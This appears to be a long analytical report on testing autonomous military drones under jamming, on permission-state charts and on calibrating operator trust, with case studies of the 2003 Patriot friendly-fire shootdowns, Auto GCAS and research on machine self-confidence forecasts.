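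Testers can reduce the disturbance by using a weaker jammer at closer range. By the inverse-square law, a jammer at a tenth of the distance needs a hundredth of the power to produce the same signal at the drone. But at the same flight speed, the signal strength then changes ten times as fast. Interference that would build up over 100 seconds in combat builds up over 10, so the drone passes the jammer before a 15-second timer goes off.

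Simulators avoid the problem of permission, but the radio conditions they simulate are only as accurate as their assumptions. In the earlier example with a 10-watt transmitter, a simulator that uses the square law predicts that the drone will lose its link 1.4 km from the jammer. If the real terrain follows a cube law, the drone loses its link at 2.7 km. At 100 km/h, it then has 96 seconds left to fly without a link instead of 49. Under the invented rule that an operator's selection expires after 60 seconds, the drone would be allowed to finish its attack in the simulator but not in the real terrain. Only a flight in similar terrain would reveal this small error in the radio model.

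Secrecy limits both methods. An enemy hides its newest jamming signals and decoys until it needs them, so testers work partly from guesses. Engineers may not be allowed to see the intelligence they need. According to the guidebook, sensors and data links at different classification levels often have separate, poorly connected test facilities. Armed forces also have reason to conceal their own tests, because a record of how a drone fails would help the enemy.

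### Cuts at the testing office

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), wrote Manual 5000.101 and must approve exceptions to it for weapons on its oversight list. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions the law does not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress, examined the effects in its audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

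Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, gave GAO's main figures in an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. For about two months, staff also could not access the central store of test data, which a contractor managed.

The staff cuts do not fully explain why the list shrank. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and that the office decided others no longer needed oversight. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024. Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, often outside their expertise, and specifically mentioned gaps in electronic warfare. GAO found a greater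 risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening.

According to the letter, the office had also taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website by 31 July 2026. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money. Hegseth's order put the saving at more than $300 million a year. Without the reports, outsiders have a harder time finding out whether anyone tested a weapon under jamming, let alone how it performed.

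### Charting permissions during an attack

Oktenli notes that current rules already call for most of the necessary tests but do not make a weapon's permission state over time a standard measurement. He proposes that testers plot this state throughout a simulated attack. They would check whether permission ends at the declared point, whether it returns too early, whether pulsed interference makes it switch back and forth, and whether old evidence still holds after a software change.

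An invented test of the imaginary drone shows what a chart could add. Under the same rules as before, permission to attack the selected gun ends as soon as the position sources disagree, returns after five clean readings taken one per second, and expires 60 seconds after the selection.

| Time | What happens | Permission under the rules | Permission recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 s | The operator selects the gun; positions agree | Attack | Attack |
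| 10–20 s | Spoofing makes the positions disagree | None | Attack until 12 s |
| 20–23 s | The spoofer pauses | None | Attack from 21 s |
| 23–40 s | Spoofing resumes | None | Attack until 25 s |
| 40–60 s | Spoofing ends | Attack from 45 s | Attack from 41 s |
| 60–70 s | The selection has expired | None | Attack; the drone hits the gun at 70 s |

This flight would count as a success if measured by hit rate, but the chart shows three faults: the software withdrew permission two seconds late, restored it after one clean reading instead of five, and did not apply the time limit. For 20 of the 70 seconds, the drone had permission it should not have had. If a harvester had crossed the camera's view during those seconds, the rules would not have protected it.

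The chart is useful because it shows dangerous behaviour even when no harm follows. Wrong attacks may be too rare to count in 300 flights, but a permission could return too early in almost every flight with pulsed interference, so testers need far fewer flights to find this problem.

Permission software is also much simpler than an image recogniser, so engineers may be able to check it by formal verification, which uses mathematics to examine every possible state of a program instead of a sample. They could then prove that the software never restores permission before five clean readings. Neither the proof nor the chart can show that a "clean" reading is accurate, or that the selected object is a gun.

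### Should armies test first or learn in use?

Supporters of fast fielding can argue that only the front line tests a system against the real enemy. If jamming methods change every month, a six-month test programme measures performance against methods the enemy has already abandoned. Combat also provides thousands of flights in the right conditions, which no test range can match. Even the guidebook treats complete testing before deployment as often impossible, and recommends monitoring and further tests after fielding.

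Delaying a system to test it can also lead to deaths. Suppose a guidance module would double a unit's hit rate from 15% to 30%, and the unit launches 200 drones a month. If testing delays the module by six months, the unit scores 180 fewer hits, and some of the guns it would have destroyed will kill soldiers or civilians. In the meantime, the unit may use artillery or an older drone that falls wherever jamming brings it down, so demanding near-perfection from the new drone could increase the total harm.

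Official guidance can fall behind. The office that produced the guidebook held its first workshop on testing autonomous systems in 2015 and planned to publish in 2024, according to *Autonomous Systems*, a page on the Pentagon's research office website. The guidebook came out in September 2025.

One reason to test a weapon before using it is that a weapon that explodes after losing its link sends back no feedback, so nobody can learn from its use. Suppose a fault makes a drone hit the wrong object on 1% of flights. An army that launches 10,000 of these drones will hit about 100 wrong objects and may never learn about most of them. Three hundred instrumented test flights would have had a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once and would have used up 3% of the drones.

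Every copy of a system has the same fault, so an enemy who finds it can use it against the whole fleet at once. If such faults are first discovered in combat, civilians near the target bear much of the risk without having agreed to it, and soldiers can suffer too. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam.

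Testing need not slow delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the Pentagon considers modernising its tests crucial to getting weapons to troops faster. Programmes have blamed delays partly on problems that tests uncovered, and GAO argues that testers could help avoid such delays by taking a more active part in development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) adds that requiring mature technologies could make rapid delivery possible.

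The argument for fielding systems quickly is stronger than the argument against it when failures are visible and mainly destroy equipment. If a reconnaissance drone gets lost under jamming, its crew will know that it didn't return, and engineers can try a new version the next week. The argument is also fairly strong for terminal guidance against a target an operator has chosen, provided that another drone films the impact. It is weak for a weapon that selects targets after losing contact, because its owners are least likely to see its worst errors.

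The delay cited in the argument for fast fielding also depends on how much testing is required. No flight programme will establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for software that changes every month, so waiting for that result would mean never fielding the weapon. Fifteen days of varied flights, with a red team and a chart of permissions, is a much smaller requirement and would catch many common faults before they reached every drone in the fleet, but only if testers can find a range where they are allowed to use a jammer.

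## Do operators trust autonomous systems too much or too little?

No test programme covers every condition, so crews have to use their own judgement for the rest. Before each launch, the operators of the imaginary drone must decide whether it will cope with the jamming, decoys and weather ahead. Operators can trust a machine too much, which has contributed to deaths, or too little, which leads them to leave useful machines switched off. The same missing reports can lead one crew to trust a machine too much and another to trust it too little.

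### Misuse, disuse and the grounds for trust

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary, including "misuse" and "disuse", in a 1997 paper. Launching a drone over snow, where its recogniser fails, is misuse, while grounding it in summer because it failed in winter is disuse. They also described "abuse", in which designers or managers automate a task without considering how this affects the people who must work with the machine.

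John Lee and Katrina See added an account of what trust rests on in 2004. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, summarises their three bases:

- **Performance:** what the machine does. The drone hit its target on nine of its last ten flights.
- **Process:** how it works. The crew knows that the drone gives up its permission to attack when its position sources disagree.
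- **Purpose:** why someone built it. The designers meant it for guns that stay in one place, not for moving vehicles.

When the link drops, the crew must rely on the drone's record and on what they know about how it works and what it was designed to do. That knowledge helps only if it is correct. The Fire Scout's operators expected their helicopter to fly home after losing contact, but it flew towards Washington.

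### How researchers measure calibration

The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire. Beltrão and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in a civilian system on a seven-step scale, and they treat "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. That is reasonable, but a score alone can't show whether someone trusts a system too much or too little, because that also depends on how reliable the system is. Moderate trust may still be too much for a drone that fails on half its flights. The respondents had also only watched a short video about the system, and Beltrão and colleagues acknowledge that it is not known how far a general willingness to trust affects behaviour.

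Some researchers measure calibration error by subtracting the machine's reliability from the operator's stated trust, both on a scale from 0 to 100. An operator who gives a trust rating of 80 to a drone that succeeds half the time has an error of 30 points. This assumes that a rating of 80 means the operator expects the drone to succeed 80% of the time, which the operator may not have meant.

Others count how often people follow a machine's advice. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two ideas are different. A simple count can mislead. Suppose a recogniser is right 80% of the time, and an operator who rejects wrong advice always makes the right decision instead. An operator who follows all the advice will be right 80% of the time, while one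 who rejects only the wrong advice will follow it less often but always be right.

- Operator A follows all the advice and is right 80% of the time.
- Operator B follows 80% of the advice, chosen at random, and is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.
- Operator C follows 95% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, and is right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 92% of the time.

B and C each follow 80% of the recogniser's advice, and the recogniser is right 80% of the time, yet B does worse than someone who always follows it. To rely on a machine well, an operator has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. If a drone will lose its link, its operator has to judge this before launch.

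Benk and Sokol also object that calibration assumes someone can tell whether the machine was right. They accept the concept for well-defined problems but think researchers have stretched it to decisions where the goals and options are themselves unclear. Launching a drone into jamming is partly such a decision. Nobody may ever learn what the drone hit, and how far to trust it is only part of the commander's choice, since the commander could also wait, send a fibre-optic drone or use artillery.

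### When failures do not report back

Missing reports can distort trust even if operators reason carefully. Suppose a unit flies 100 missions, and jamming affects 40 of them.

- Without jamming: 60 missions, 90% success = 54 successes
- With jamming: 40 missions, 50% success = 20 successes
- All missions: 74 successes out of 100 = 74%

If the operator receives reports only from missions without jamming, they see 54 successes in 60 reports, or 90%. That is 16 percentage points above the true rate for all missions and 40 points above the rate for jammed ones. Relying on this figure, a commander who launches only when the chance of success is above 70% would send the drone into jamming, where its real chance of success is 50%.

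More experience makes the mistake harder to correct, because the operator becomes surer of the 90% figure even though it is wrong for jammed missions. The margin of error around that figure shrinks from about 8 points either way after 60 reports to about 2 points after 600.

Another crew might assume that every silent drone has failed. It would put the overall success rate at 54%, which is 20 points too low, and the rate under jamming at zero, which is 50 points too low. This crew might stop using a drone that still destroys a gun on half of its jammed flights. From the reports alone, a crew can tell only that between 54 and 94 of the 100 missions succeeded. Whether it trusts the drone too much or too little depends on what it assumes about the 40 missions with no report.

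A few extra reports don't necessarily help. Suppose scouts later find the wrecked target after 10 of the 20 successful jammed missions, while nobody reports the failures. The record would then contain 64 successes in 70 reports, or 91%, which is slightly further from the true rate than before. To correct the estimate, the unit would have to learn the outcomes of a fair sample of jammed missions, including failures.

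### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military cases of overtrust involve Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and a crew in a van decides whether to fire. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main use was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

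Hawley's 2007 study for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the 2003 Iraq war. Nine were against Iraqi missiles. The other two destroyed a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

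The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They could also check the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a radio query, but the Tornado did not answer. Its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the Tornado's crew did not know about the fault either.

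The computer already used the lack of an IFF response as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew's check seemed independent but relied on the same evidence. A single fault in the Tornado therefore affected both the classification and the check.

The battery was also partly cut off because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area, and the inquiry thought that picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, which may have been partly due to its poor links. The codes might not have saved the Tornado, since an IFF unit without power may not reply in any mode.

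According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley puts the time at less than 10 seconds, and neither source explains the difference. The inquiry's figure seems more reliable, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses.

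The US military found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within the rules of engagement and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained. The British inquiry called them fully trained, but said their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi threats or false alarms.

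On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. According to a US Central Command summary reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it and the unit it was defending.

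Because each report made the others more convincing, the operators became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile, and the centre ordered two launches. The target was a plane, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. The summary did not explain how the operators mistook the plane for a much faster missile, and nobody was disciplined.

Agreement between two batteries with the same type of equipment and similar training is weak evidence that either is right, as it is between image recognisers trained on the same pictures. Contact between units spread the error here, whereas in the Tornado case the crew had too little contact with other units.

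### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team how the Army had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable. He was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation".

Hawley traces that trust to Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, which encouraged a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Operational tests later showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training, so the effect on crews was much the same as that of the silent drones in the earlier example.

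Training made matters worse. The Army's inquiry, quoted by Hawley, criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgement. Crews believed they were ready for combat because they performed the routines well. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they largely did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles, so even a very low error rate could lead Patriot to shoot down friendly aircraft. The identification friend or foe (IFF) mode meant to protect those aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises.

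Yet Patriot was good at its main task, shooting down missiles. The board judged that eight of the nine missile engagements succeeded and that the ninth probably did. Across all 11 US engagements, a crew that fired whenever the system reported a missile would have been right nine times, or 82%, though the public figures don't include false reports on which crews held fire. The crews had good reason to trust Patriot to hit missiles, but much less reason to trust it to tell missiles from aircraft.

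Overtrust was only one of several causes. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the routing of aircraft and the faulty IFF. A more sceptical crew might have saved the Tornado. But scepticism is more useful when operators have independent information to check, and the crew would still have seen a missile symbol with no friendly reply and had little help from other units.

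### What the inquiries recommended

The British recommendations focused on the aircraft and the airspace. The inquiry recommended research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and those running operations. The senior officer who reviewed the findings added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every type of failure. With these changes, the Tornado's crew would have known that the Patriot battery could not identify them.

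The American recommendations dealt more with the operators. Hawley's team wanted the Army to have more expert crews and to redesign the division of work so that soldiers, not the automated system, made the final firing decisions. The Defense Science Board called for a repaired IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft, better sharing of radar tracks and more operator control. It also wanted training to include confusing scenarios and surprises.

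The Army was slow to solve the problem. In 2006 it tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults. Crews finished their training without reaching the required performance, and Hawley reports that simulated friendly fire and the conditions that cause it were still "all-too-frequent". The later request to release the software mostly omitted these human problems.

Other air-defence crews have shot down friendly aircraft since then, but the public accounts don't establish that they trusted automation too much. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea and hit one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, and found that the captain had low situational awareness. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters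 during an Iranian attack. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued the next day, gave no cause.

### A system that pilots learned to trust

The risk with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014, was that pilots would trust it too little. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. Fighter pilots had reason to resist a computer that could take the controls at low altitude, but a pilot who switched it off would lose its protection.

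Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, identified three main influences on test pilots' willingness to accept the system. The designers had worked to eliminate nuisance activations, in which the system takes over unnecessarily. The escape manoeuvre resembled what a pilot would do. Training let pilots see for themselves that the system was reliable.

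*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), by Ho, Sadler and colleagues, reports on interviews with operational F-16 pilots from the first year of a field study. The pilots generally accepted and trusted the system, although nuisance activations remained a concern.

These influences fit Lee and See's account well. The low number of false activations is evidence of performance, a familiar manoeuvre makes the process understandable, and the system's purpose is to save the pilot's own life. Pilots also get unusually good feedback, because they feel every activation and can usually judge from the cockpit whether they needed it.

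A crew cannot get that kind of feedback from a drone that has lost contact. Designers could still make the drone respond to a lost link with a familiar manoeuvre, one that an experienced crew would have ordered. This would make its behaviour easier for crews to predict, but it might also make it easier for the enemy to predict.

### What experiments with people have found

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the largest experiments on trust in military AI, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They studied when people show automation bias (unwarranted reliance on a machine) and when they show algorithm aversion (unwarranted reluctance to use one). Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a decision aid that the researchers described as either an AI or a human. The researchers preregistered their predictions.

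In one study, people's trust in AI depended partly on how much they knew about it. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how overconfident people were and whether the aid was described as AI or human.

A short introduction to AI could therefore do harm if it gives operators confidence without teaching them where a system fails. That would fit the Patriot crews, who knew the routines but not the system's record of misclassification. But the participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, so the effect may be larger or smaller for trained soldiers.

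In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) measured how trust changes during a task. Fifty-one people supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 km across. Participants decided how widely to spread the robots out. A wider formation searched faster but was worse at confirming survivors. Whenever their trust changed, participants reported it in steps of 5 percentage points, and the program paused if they reported nothing for 45 seconds.

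Of 49 participants, 29 (about 59%) changed their trust at roughly similar speeds after good and bad performance. Another 16 (33%) lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. The remaining 4 (8%) gained trust quickly and lost it slowly, but that group is too small to support firm conclusions. Williams and colleagues also infer that some people responded differently in their second session than in their first.

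If soldiers vary in the same way, one visible failure could leave two operators of the same drone with very different levels of trust. A commander who looked only at the unit's average level of trust would miss this difference. The one-third of operators who lose trust quickly might stop using the drone, while others would carry on much as before.

### The least reliable robot and the highest trust

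The main result of Kalluri's 2026 study is that simulated operators trusted the least reliable robots most. These robots completed only 33.4% of their tasks, yet trust in them averaged 73.2 out of 100. The operators were software agents whose trust rose and fell according to rules Kalluri had written, so the result is not an observation of human behaviour.

Each scenario had five simulated people working with five robots for about 33 simulated hours, and Kalluri ran it 50 times. The scenarios did not all start with the same level of trust:

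| Scenario | Robot reliability setting | Task success | Trust at start | Trust at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 33.4% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50.8% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 |
| High workload | 70% | 50.9% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 |
| Optimal | 82% | 57.0% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 63.8% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 |

Trust in the unreliable robots ended highest mainly because it started highest. It rose less than trust in the other robots, and trust in the most reliable robots rose most. The scenarios also differed in other ways, such as how much the robots communicated, and trust has more room to rise from 20 than from 70. Still, the table is not evidence that unreliability creates trust. When Kalluri changed one setting at a time in separate runs, greater reliability increased trust more than any other factor.

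More worryingly, trust rose even when the robots failed at two tasks in three. Kalluri presents this as a warning that overtrust can survive repeated failure. The rise may instead come from the model's rules, which also let trust grow in ways other than through successful tasks. The model reproduced only four of eight effects within the range found in studies of real people.

The study also shows that whether operators appear to trust robots too much or too little can depend on what their trust is compared with. Kalluri's calibration errors match the gap between final trust and the robots' reliability setting. By that measure, the baseline operators trusted their robots about 11 points too little (58.6 against 70), but compared with the share of tasks that succeeded, they trusted them about 8 points too much (58.6 against 50.8). The same reversal occurs in the high-workload and optimal scenarios.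 For a jammed drone, trust could be compared with how well its software works or with how often the whole mission succeeds. Researchers need to say which they mean before they call an operator too trusting.

### Trust when the link is cut

Almost none of this research covers operators who have lost contact with a machine. The Patriot crews had poor links to other units in one case but could always see their own radar screens. F-16 pilots sit inside the aircraft they are judging, and Horowitz and Kahn's participants could look at the aircraft they had to identify. Supervisors of search robots had a live display. Kalluri's simulated operators could observe nearby robots, although some outcomes were more visible than others.

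This does not show what operators conclude about a drone when they lose contact with it. Williams and colleagues used a model that measures performance by comparing the recent rate of finding survivors with a longer-term average. If the display froze, the recent rate would fall to zero, and the lost link would count as poor performance. Real operators might also lose trust in a drone that is working well, or they might assume that it is still working as it did before they lost contact.

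A modest change to that experiment could help settle the question. Researchers could freeze the display for several minutes, let the robots do well in some sessions and badly in others, and ask participants to estimate the result before they see it. They would also need to withhold the result from some participants over many sessions, to imitate a weapon that never transmits its results.

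## What can replace a live check on the system?

After losing contact with a drone, a crew still has what it learned before launch and any messages that get through. Later it may also have investigators' findings. What the crew learned before launch is usually the most useful, because it can use that knowledge to decide not to launch.

### Telling the crew what to expect

The simplest briefing states the system's operating envelope. For the imaginary drone it might read: "This drone was tested by day over open farmland, with up to ten minutes of GPS jamming. It was not tested over snow, over towns or against heated decoys. Permission to attack ends 60 seconds after you select the gun." The briefing needs to include the untested conditions, because a crew may assume the drone is approved for use over snow if the briefing doesn't mention it.

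The crew also needs a success rate for each condition. The drone in the missing-reports example succeeded on 90% of flights without jamming and 50% of flights with it. Its overall rate of 74% is too low for the first kind of flight and too high for the second.

Each rate should be reported with its number of trials. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives the example of two self-driving cars that must distinguish people from objects at night in the rain. One is right 90% of the time over more than 1,000 attempts, the other 99% of the time over fewer than 100. If the second car made one error in 99 attempts, its error rate is probably below 5%, so it is still the better choice. If it had made no errors in only ten attempts, its error rate would probably be below 26%, and a rider couldn't tell which car was better.

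Crews should also see the drone fail during training. If a fault appears on 1% of flights, a trainee who flies 20 practice missions has an 18% chance of seeing it, so instructors have to stage it. They could cut the trainee's display, ask what the drone did next, and then play back the recording. This gives trainees feedback they won't get from a real mission without a link. Staged failures can make a drone seem less reliable than it is, so trainees also need to know the real failure rates.

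### How a machine forecasts its own success

A machine can also estimate its own chance of success, which researchers call machine self-confidence. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) bases this estimate on five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning software, how well the machine's model fits the world, how well its goals fit the user's intent, and its past experience. The paper gives detailed calculations only for the first two.

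Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, calculated the expected outcome for a simulated robot crossing a grid of craters and debris:

1. The software simulated the journey 100 times, including random slips on debris.
2. It scored each run, with 100 points for reaching the goal, minus 100 for falling into a crater and minus 1 for every move.
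3. It compared the scores above a threshold with those below, taking their size into account. A user would normally set the threshold, but the study fixed it at zero.
4. It turned the result into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good".

Such a forecast depends on the accuracy of the simulation. In the missing-reports example, jamming affects 40% of flights and the drone succeeds 74% of the time. If the drone's simulation includes jamming on only 10% of flights, the forecast will be 86%. Israelsen and colleagues point out more generally that a machine's competence can drop sharply when any one of its design assumptions fails. Self-forecasts are therefore likely to be least accurate when an enemy does something the designers left out of the simulation.

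DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML) aimed to build machines that learn their own limits and report them. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes how a team at BAE Systems trained a neural network to judge a car's distance from obstacles. The team trained it on half of a set of 80,000 simulated images, which covered conditions such as rain, snow and night. A second program learned which conditions went with which errors.

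The second program's performance estimates were 80% accurate when it had to summarise a few combinations of conditions, and 99% accurate when it could use all the detail it had learned. A briefing short enough for a crew to remember may therefore lose some accuracy. All the images came from one simulator, so the result doesn't show that the program would cope with a new kind of smoke or decoy. DARPA's *CAML* page lists the programme as complete.

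A general-purpose model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a live check. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow confidence signals without tracking their own competence.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − result)², where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A lower score is better. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) combines it with two other measures, calibration error and ranking. Calibration error is the gap between the forecasts and the actual success rate. Ranking is the chance that a success had a higher forecast than a failure, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

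Applied to the 100 flights in the missing-reports example, these measures give:

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every flight | 0.218 | 16 points | 0.50 |
| 74% for every flight | 0.192 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% without jamming, 50% with it | 0.154 | 0 | 0.75 |

If 74% of flights succeed, a forecast of 74% for every flight is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a commander decide which flights to cancel. Ranking flights correctly by risk isn't enough either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) mainly tests whether robots succeed less often on tasks where their uncertainty is higher. An uncertainty measure that passes this test can show which of two flights is riskier, but not whether either is safe enough to launch.

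All these scores require known results. If only the 60 flights without jamming report back, the overconfident forecast of 90% for every flight scores 0.09, the same as the forecast that allows for jamming. The 74% forecast scores worse, at 0.116. A unit that chose its forecasting software based on these reports could easily pick the overconfident version.

A machine can partly avoid this problem by learning from smaller steps. The robot in *CAPEX* (2026) records whether it reached each waypoint and uses the record to correct its stated probabilities. It then follows its plan only as far as the next waypoint it is unlikely to reach, and looks again. A drone could do this without a link, but under spoofing it would record waypoints as reached when it had not reached them.

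### Do forecasts and explanations help people decide?

Conlon and colleagues tested their robot's forecasts on 155 people recruited online, who could steer the robot, let it drive itself or abort. Some saw the calculated labels and others saw random ones. Teams failed significantly less often with the calculated labels than with none, and they aborted more often. Participants' stated trust in the robot hardly changed.

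Participants tended to follow a label whether or not it was accurate, so a bad forecast could do real harm. They could take the controls when the robot reported low confidence, whereas a drone crew facing jamming can only cancel the launch or choose another weapon, so it may benefit less from a forecast.

People can also feel better informed without judging better. For *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each saw 16 household tasks with different combinations of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and the same two details for a similar task. Participants then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing.

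All four kinds of information made people feel better able to assess the robot, but only the estimated success rate improved their predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. Someone who predicted success every time would have done slightly better, because the robots succeeded at about 66% of the tasks on average. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. The estimates were also measured success rates, so they were more accurate than a working robot's forecasts would probably be.

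Descriptions of failures may still be worth including in a briefing. A crew that knows a drone tends to drift towards debris can keep people away from debris, even if the crew can't predict which flights will go wrong. But designers shouldn't assume that an explanation improved users' decisions just because users were satisfied with it.

### Messages when the link returns

During the mission, a link that works for two seconds in every thirty can still carry useful reports. A 200-bit status message could hold the drone's position, its permission state, the target it is following and the time. At 1,000 bits per second, that message would take 0.2 seconds to send, while a 100-kilobyte picture would need more than 13 minutes of transmission time. The crew could therefore learn that the drone is following an object but not see what the object is.

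Operators of underwater vehicles routinely lack a live check on them, because sound travels slowly through water and carries little data. Rahmati, Arjula and Pompili (2019), in *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles*, cite a scheme in which a vehicle reports its path only when the path changes. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes a surface vehicle that relays messages between acoustic and radio links. The paper also cites a study of simulated missions in which adding a chat interface to the usual chart improved experienced operators' awareness of the situation.

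An operator who regains contact has to catch up quickly. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships supervised from shore and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. A link that returns briefly under attack can involve both. Designers should therefore put the permission state and any change of plan before explanations in the message.

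A message received during an attack may be forged. To detect forgeries, engineers add an authentication code, a number calculated from the message and a secret key. An enemy without the key would have to guess the code, and each guess at a 64-bit code has a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being right. Adding a counter to each message lets the receiver reject old messages that the enemy has recorded and sent again.

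A valid authentication code shows that a message came from something holding the key and wasn't altered on the way, but not that its contents are true. A spoofed drone will send an authenticated report of the wrong position, and an enemy who has captured a drone may have its key. The enemy can also choose when to jam, so the reports that get through may be unrepresentative. The crew can catch some errors by comparing reports. For example, two positions 5 km apart and one minute apart imply a speed of 300 km/h, three times the drone's top speed.

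### What silence means

Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, work out what a receiver can infer from hearing nothing:

- If a sender always reports problems and its messages always arrive, silence means that all is well.
- If the sender can fail, silence means either that all is well or that something has failed.
- If at most *f* senders can fail, and *f* + 1 senders that would each report the same problem are all silent, the problem is absent.

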